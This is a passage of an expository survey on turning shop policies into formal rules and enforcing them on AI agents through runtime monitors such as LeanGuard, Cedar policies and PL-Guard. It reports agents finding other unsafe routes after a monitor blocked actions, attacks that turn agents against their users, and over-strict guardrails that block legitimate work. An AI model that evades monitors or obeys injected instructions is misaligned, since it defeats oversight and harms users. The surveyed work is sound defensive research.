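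The specifications appeared in three forms: a formula, a decision tree, and indented English text with words in place of symbols. People preferred the English, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

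The result casts some doubt on the idea of showing people an English sentence generated from the formula. However, the task was harder than checking a translation. Participants had to imagine every plan the rules allowed, whereas the head of customer service only has to decide whether one sentence matches another. The participants' task was closer to judging whether the refund rule will prevent careless refunds.

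Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied the translation itself, with people who had already learned linear temporal logic. Over two years they questioned 90 students, then 57 students from the next year's course, then 29 researchers, and finally 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. There were three tasks:

- Put a formula into English.
- Write a formula for an English sentence.
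- Decide whether a sequence of states satisfies a formula. The states were combinations of coloured lights or, in the last round, the parts of a locomotive.

People made errors in all three tasks, most often when writing formulas. Some misunderstood "until", the operator that was too strong for the refund rule. Others left out "always" or "eventually", or added one that did not belong. The researchers made errors similar to the students'. The project began at a research talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic and nobody in the audience, which included some experts, noticed.

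Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about sequences and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, but the same bias seemed to be present. Correct answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except one, which involved sequences that violated the formula.

### Judging example cases

A person can decide what should happen in particular cases without reading a rule in any language, and a program can check whether the formula gives the same answers. Each formula in the table appeared earlier. The ACE formula comes from "If an assistant refunds an order then a manager approves the order", and the temporal formula is "always (refund → once approved)".

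| Case | Head of customer service | ACE formula | Temporal formula | Formula with reversed arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana approves the order, then the assistant refunds it. | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| The assistant refunds the order, and nobody ever approves it. | breach | breach | breach | fine |
| The assistant refunds the order, then Dana approves it. | breach | fine | breach | fine |
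| Dana approves the order and withdraws the approval, then the assistant refunds it. | breach | fine | fine | fine |
| Dana approves the order, and the assistant does nothing. | fine | fine | fine | breach |

Each of the three formulas fails at least one case. The head of customer service can find these errors without knowing logic or seeing a formula.

A language model can write the cases too. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling had GPT-4 write two cases for each rule, one that the rule should allow and one that it should forbid. If a solver found that the formula misclassified either case, the system tried to repair the formula. Across five sets of reasoning problems, the share of problems that passed every test ranged from 21.7% to 75.2%. At least 94% of the answers to these problems were correct,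 rising to 100% after the researchers corrected mistakes in the datasets. These results are impressive, but like the FOLIO team's test, they measure only whether the final answer was right. For the refund rule, the model's two cases would probably be the first two in the table, which expose the reversed arrow but not the missing order of events.

The three kinds of human check have different strengths:

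| What the person does | What the experiments found | Errors that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a controlled sentence | Untrained people understood most ACE sentences well. | Details that the sentence leaves out, and readings peculiar to the controlled language |
| Reads a formula | Even trained people misread temporal operators, and untrained people often overlooked bad outcomes. | Wrong operators, and cases that the formula should forbid but allows |
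| Judges example cases | None of these experiments tested this directly. | Anything that no case covers |

For a shop, combining controlled sentences with cases looks best. The sentence covers every order, including ones nobody has thought of, and the cases bring out details that people skip when they read. Amazon's service similarly lets staff read the rules in template English and uses a solver to generate test cases from the policy formulas. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing examples alongside a specification, but they have not yet tested whether this helps. Their participants approved specifications readily, so it would be wise to ask people for their own verdict on each case before showing them the formula's.

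The people responsible for the rule should also write some of the cases, before anyone chooses the formula's vocabulary. A solver can generate cases only from facts that appear in the formula. From the ACE formula, it could produce "the assistant refunds order 17 and Dana approves order 17", without indicating which came first. The head of customer service would naturally assume that the approval came first and accept the case.

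## Formal rules applied to working AI agents

Once the shop trusts its formula, a program has to apply it to the assistant's actions. An agent acts through tool calls, short structured requests such as `refund_order(order = 17, amount = 80)`. This program, called a runtime monitor, allows or denies each call before it takes effect.

### From a proposed call to a decision

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, describe a monitor whose policies are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can also check proofs. With the refund rule, it would work roughly like this:

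1. The assistant proposes to refund 80 euros on order 17. The monitor intercepts the call.
2. The monitor reads the order system and its own log of earlier events. It finds that order 17 belongs to this customer and that Dana, a manager, has approved it.
3. From these records it works out which predicates hold.
4. It evaluates the rules and allows the call.
5. It enters the refund in its log, lets the payment tool run, and then adds the outcome.

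In step 2, the customer's claim that "the manager already said yes" has no effect, because only the records count as evidence. The order of events in step 5 matters when the payment system doesn't reply. The assistant can't tell whether the money went out and may try again, but the log already contains the refund, so a rule against double refunds stops the second attempt.

Suppose the shop bans refunds on gift-card orders, and the payment record for order 17 is missing. A program that treats missing facts as false would allow the refund, because it has no record that the customer paid by gift card. LeanGuard distinguishes "false" from "could not be evaluated" and denies the call if any relevant part of the policy produces an error.

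*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) takes a more lenient approach. It checks a model's reasoning while it is still in progress, as well as its tool calls. Each rule can come out true, false or unknown, and a run complies as long as no rule comes out false. Unfinished reasoning often lacks the facts a rule needs, so stopping at every "unknown" would be pointless. For a payment, however, the shop would want an "unknown" result to block the transaction.

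### Facts from records and facts from a model

Whether a manager has approved order 17 is a question for a database. Whether a customer is asking for a refund or just complaining is a question about language, and a monitor usually needs a model to answer it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, sort the facts a monitor uses into three levels:

| Level | Where the value comes from | Example for the shop |
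|---|---|---|
| L1 | Structured records | A manager has approved the order. |
| L2 | A language model, which picks from a fixed list of values | The refund amount came from the order record, the customer or a supplier's email. |
| L3 | L1 and L2 values joined by "and", "or" and "not" | A manager has approved the order, and the amount came from the order record. |

The model supplies L2 values, and fixed rules decide whether to allow the call. Because every fact has a finite list of values, a solver can test the rules. It searches for a combination of values that the policy allows but that violates a safety condition, such as a refund with no approval. If it finds one, the developers repair the policy and repeat the search. The solver runs before the agent starts, so it doesn't slow down individual calls.

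This search covers every combination of values, but it can't check whether a value is correct. If the model labels an amount as coming from the order record when it came from an email, the monitor applies a sound policy to incorrect information.

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, keep track of the model's doubt instead of forcing a yes or no. Their system checks a chatbot's replies. For each predicate, it measures how much probability the model gives to the next word being "True" (q_T) and "False" (q_F), and computes:

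> p = q_T / (q_T + q_F)

ProbLog, a version of Prolog with probabilities, then applies the rules. Suppose a rule is broken when a request is fraudulent and the reply helps with it. If these two predicates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 and ProbLog treats them as independent, the rule is broken with probability 0.56. This is above the system's threshold of 0.5, so the system would instruct the chatbot to refuse or rewrite the reply.

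Chatterji and colleagues tested this on 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, with a separate model grading the replies:

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused or needlessly limited |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 44 | 5 |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0 | 83 |
| Language model as judge | 12 | 13 |
| PL-Guard | 1 | 36 |

PL-Guard answered far fewer harmful requests than the judge, but it refused almost three times as many harmless ones. A judge with stricter instructions might have produced similar results, so the experiment doesn't establish that the logic itself helped. A clearer benefit is that a developer can look up which predicate caused a refusal. Using 16 finer predicates instead of four reduced both kinds of error, but going from 16 to 24 changed neither.

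The refund rule shouldn't use probabilities, because the shop can look up whether a refund was approved rather than paying out when approval seems 51% likely.

### How much of a policy a program can enforce

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) estimated how many rules a program could enforce without a model's judgement. They classified by hand every requirement in the policies of three test environments.

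| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple checks, such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on the ticket. The other five needed temporal logic or a way to track information flow. The refund rule would count as simple if the order system already stored a valid approval, because the monitor would only have to read it. The sequence of events would still matter, but the order system would handle it.

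The 74% figure applies to policies that were already fairly precise. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety benchmarks for agents and found only seven with requirements specific enough to verify. Language models wrote the medical policy, and real hospitals might write different rules.

The other requirements fell into four groups. Some concern tone, such as remaining neutral. Some forbid the agent to invent information, and others require it to follow a set order of steps in a conversation. The last group needs common sense, such as the rule that the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could make this rule enforceable by blocking compensation until the customer replies with the exact word "compensation". This check would be reliable, but it would refuse compensation to a customer who wrote "I want something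 for my ruined evening".

Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, found a similar boundary with an in-car assistant. Their program handles rules that require an action as well as rules that forbid one. For example, when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close every window that is more than 20% open. A language model compiles the sentence into these fields:

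| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The assistant sets the air conditioning. |
| Fact to read | The position of each window |
| Test | Greater than 20 |
| Required action | Close that window. |

If the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the program sends the assistant's draft back with two calls to add, one for each of the first two windows. It also works out what the draft would change, so it would catch a draft that both opened a window and turned on the air conditioning. A shop could use the same method to require a receipt with every refund. A monitor that only allows or denies calls can't enforce that requirement.

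The assistant did best on tasks that tested whether it invented information, solving seven of ten in all three attempts. It did worst on ambiguous requests, solving four of ten. Code can confirm that the assistant asked the driver a question and got a "yes", but it can't determine whether the assistant should have asked. Overall, the system solved 16 of 30 tasks in all three attempts, one more than the organisers' baseline, and used more than four times as much text as the baseline did.

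### Agent instructions translated into Cedar

Hong and colleagues wrote their checks by hand. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, from June 2026, had language models write them in Cedar, Amazon's policy language. In Cedar, the refund rule stays close to the original English:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund_order", resource)
unless { context.session.manager_approved };
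```

Here "unless" has its "if not" sense, so an approval lifts only this ban.

The translation system works in a loop. A program first builds a schema, which lists the permitted actions and facts, from the definitions of the agent's tools. A generator, Gemini 3 Pro, then writes candidate rules from the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the policy. Two critics examine them:

- The *hard critic* is an ordinary program. It rejects bad syntax, names that are missing from the schema, rules that can never apply and rules that contradict each other.
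- The *soft critic* is a language model. It judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text.

The generator revises its rules in response to both.

The test used the 88-rule medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study. They had hand-coded only 23 of the rules, partly because others needed medical knowledge they lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The Cedar rules covered more of the policy, but some came from the earlier team's code because the policy text didn't contain the necessary details.

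The researchers then replayed recorded runs of a medical agent and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. In one set of 300 runs, the agent had general web requests as tools and no guardrails. It tried to write to a patient's record in 89 of them, and Cedar would have blocked them all. When the agent had purpose-built tools and no guardrails, it tried to write to a record in 84 runs, and Cedar would have blocked 79.

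These figures can't distinguish good rules from over-strict ones. A single rule banning all writing would also have blocked 89 of 89. The 300 tasks were ordinary clinical requests, none designed to provoke a violation, so many of the blocked entries may have been what the doctor wanted. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to get confirmation before writing, and one also required it to restate who the patient was.

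The figures also don't show that the rules made the agent useless. The rules were applied to recordings, and a live agent might have responded to a denial by asking for confirmation and then finishing the task. Settling the question would require having people sort the attempted writes into proper and improper ones, or running the agent with the rules in place and counting completed tasks. The study did neither. It does warn that overly narrow policies lead developers to switch off the protection.

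Cedar also can't express the order of events. It evaluates one request at a time, using only the facts supplied with it, and has no operator such as "once" or "since". In the study, another program read the history first and passed Cedar yes-or-no values, such as whether a write had been confirmed or repeated an earlier one. A similar program would have to set `manager_approved` in the refund rule by checking that the approval came before the refund and was still valid. Cedar's analysis can't find mistakes in that program.

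The published rules have a related weakness. Many of them apply only if the summary of the history is present, and a base rule allows anything that no ban covers. If the summary were missing, the confirmation rule could let through a write that needed confirmation but had not received it.

### Rules about earlier events in LeanGuard

LeanGuard, from November 2026, puts the history inside the policy language. A policy has three kinds of rule. A *permit* authorises a type of action, a *requirement* adds a condition, and a *forbid* blocks an action outright. The monitor combines them like this:

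> allow ↔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid applies) ∧ (no evaluation error)

Anything without a permit is therefore denied by default, unlike in the Cedar study. Rules can use three operators about the past: "previous", "once" and "since". They can also be limited to a period of time or to events that concern the same order. The shop might write:

> permit: the assistant may use the refund tool
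>
> requirement: (¬withdrawn) since approved
>
> forbid: the customer paid by gift card

The requirement means that a manager approved the order at some point and nobody has withdrawn the approval since. The monitor therefore denies a refund if someone has withdrawn the approval, whereas "once approved" would allow it.

Sankar and colleagues also proved that the monitor evaluates such rules correctly for every policy and every history. They defined the meaning of the rules separately from the monitor, in an existing temporal logic, and proved that the monitor's answer matches that logic. Because the logic looks forwards in time, they read the log backwards from the newest event, so that "once" becomes "eventually" and "since" becomes "until". Lean checks the proof when it builds the policy, so individual calls need no new proof.

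The proof shows that the monitor applies its formula correctly, but not that the formula matches the English. A language model drafted the policies for the test, and people corrected them by hand. The guarantee also assumes that the records are accurate, that every important call goes through the monitor, and that the system correctly records what the customer agreed to in the conversation.

The main test used 278 customer-service tasks and five Qwen models of different sizes. In one version, an agent whose call was denied learned only that the call had not gone through. In another, the agent also learned which rule it had broken and received a hint.

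| | No monitor | Denial only | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls carried out | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations flagged by a judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the monitor allows only calls that satisfy the policy. The figure of 33 is a minimum because whether a customer had agreed to an action could not be determined from the recordings. With feedback, the overall drop in completed tasks is small enough to be due to chance. But completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in the retail tasks, which are the most relevant to a shop, while it rose slightly in the airline and telecom tasks.

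The 33 calls came from 2% of the conversations without a monitor, whereas Hong and colleagues found violations in 20% of airline tasks with GPT-5 and 52% with GPT-4o. The two studies used different models and also counted violations differently. Sankar and colleagues counted only calls that took effect, while Hong and colleagues counted any run that would have triggered a guardrail, including runs where the agent couldn't supply the information a check needed.

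The judge, another language model, looked for breaches of the full English policy. With feedback on, it still flagged 88 conversations, and LeanGuard had allowed every call in all of them. Some involved requirements that nobody had formalised, and others involved incorrect records of a customer's consent. But the judge was also wrong in some cases, including 18 in which it objected to the agent switching on roaming for a customer whose records showed that the phone line was abroad. The 6.5% is therefore only a rough guide to how much the formal rules leave out.

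Lean can also search for a permitted version of a denied call. Sankar and colleagues tried this afterwards on 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call, and found a provably acceptable correction for 88. Of these corrections, 64 directed a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so the experiment didn't measure how much they would help.

### The cost of blocking

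Withholding authority from agents can stop attacks, but it can also prevent the agents from doing their work. In a second test, LeanGuard protected agents from people trying to turn them against their users. The agents could read records but had no authority to change anything.

| | No monitor | LeanGuard, read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
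| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Half of the lost legitimate tasks were medical ones in which the agent couldn't register the patient. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75% and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A shop that issues refunds can't use this set-up, because its assistant has to be able to make changes.

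In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the text of the reply, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. A monitor that checks only tool calls can't prevent this kind of harm.

Studies disagree about how blocking unsafe actions generally affects task success. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. In Hong and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-5's success rate rose with guardrails from 59% to 72% on the in-car tasks and from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks, although the second gain could easily be chance.

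The content of the denial may explain some of the difference. Hong and colleagues' guardrails returned an explanation of what was wrong, and the agents often used it to find a permitted action. In the LeanGuard test, feedback raised the number of denied actions that agents later completed properly from 34 to 48, but 48 is still only 9% of denied actions. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the main claims in this field as very weak, so a shop would do better to measure how guardrails affect its own tasks than to rely on these figures.

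### Guaranteed safe AI

A monitor can guarantee that no refund goes out without a recorded approval. It can't guarantee that the shop loses no money to fraud, because that depends on what happens after the call. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving things about such outcomes. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
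- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The proof depends on the specification and the world model. If the specification contains the refund rule with its arrow reversed, a system can satisfy it while refunding unapproved orders. If the world model assumes that only managers can press the "approve" button, and a trainee has borrowed Dana's password, the proof is still mathematically valid but doesn't apply to the actual shop.

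An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world for n steps with probability at least:

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the shop's model is wrong about at most one refund in 1,000. Over 1,000 refunds, the guaranteed probability of success falls to about 37%, though the true probability may be much higher. Someone also has to estimate ε, and the proof doesn't show whether the estimate is correct.

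Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI's internal model could be accurate without people being able to read and audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and readability in models of human behaviour. They suggest proving safety for a whole range of things people might do, much as a realisability check does with managers and customers. The wider the range, the less one can prove. For example, no rule about approvals can prevent fraud if managers might approve anything.

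They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because an engineer can test an explicit assumption while the system runs and switch to a safer mode if the assumption fails. In the shop, a program could pause refunds if one account approved orders from two cities at once.

A separate objection concerns the specification, because "harm" is vague and a measurable substitute may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the substitute. An assistant told to minimise complaints could make it harder to complain. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to safety need some formal statement of what the AI should aim for. That applies only loosely to training on English principles, where a learned score can replace a definition. They also answer that AI could help to write and criticise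 specifications. People would still have to decide whether a proposed specification is what they want.

Proofs about software also used to need a great deal of expert work, but that objection has weakened. In interwhen, a language model writes a specification in Lean, then a program to check it, then a proof that the two agree, and people need to review only the specification. Bhat and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any mistakes a model makes when extracting facts from the agent's reasoning, so their system, like ActGov, depends on those facts being correct.

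Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with narrow guarantees, such as one that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. The refund rule is a similarly narrow target because it needs no definition of harm or prediction of how customers will behave.

### What these systems use instead of ACE and SBVR

None of the agent systems described above translates its rules through ACE or SBVR. Other components do some of the same work:

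| Task | ACE or SBVR | Agent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the vocabulary | SBVR's terms and fact types | Cedar's schema, ActGov's fixed lists of values, LeanGuard's predicates |
| Separating duties, bans and permissions | SBVR's modal operators | LeanGuard's permits, requirements and forbids |
| Turning English into rules | ACE's parser | A language model, with a person or another model checking the result |
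| Explaining a rule to its author | ACE's paraphrase | Cedar's readable syntax, LeanGuard's hints |

The replacements for the vocabulary work well and improve on SBVR in one respect. Cedar's schema comes from the agent's actual tools, so a rule can't refer to an action the agent doesn't have, whereas SBVR would accept "assistant refunds order" even if the shop had no refund tool.

The replacements for the parser and the paraphrase are weaker. In the Cedar study, a language model judged whether the rules matched the policy. With interwhen, a person reviews the specification but has to read Lean. LeanGuard's hints are in English, but nobody has proved that they match the rules, and an agent sees them only after a denial. The head of customer service could probably follow the short Cedar rule above, but not the 583 lines of Lean in LeanGuard's three customer-service policies. Amazon's Automated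 Reasoning checks come closer to what this person needs, because they display rules in template English. A fixed program that turned each Lean rule into an English sentence, like the one described earlier for first-order formulas, would do the same for LeanGuard.
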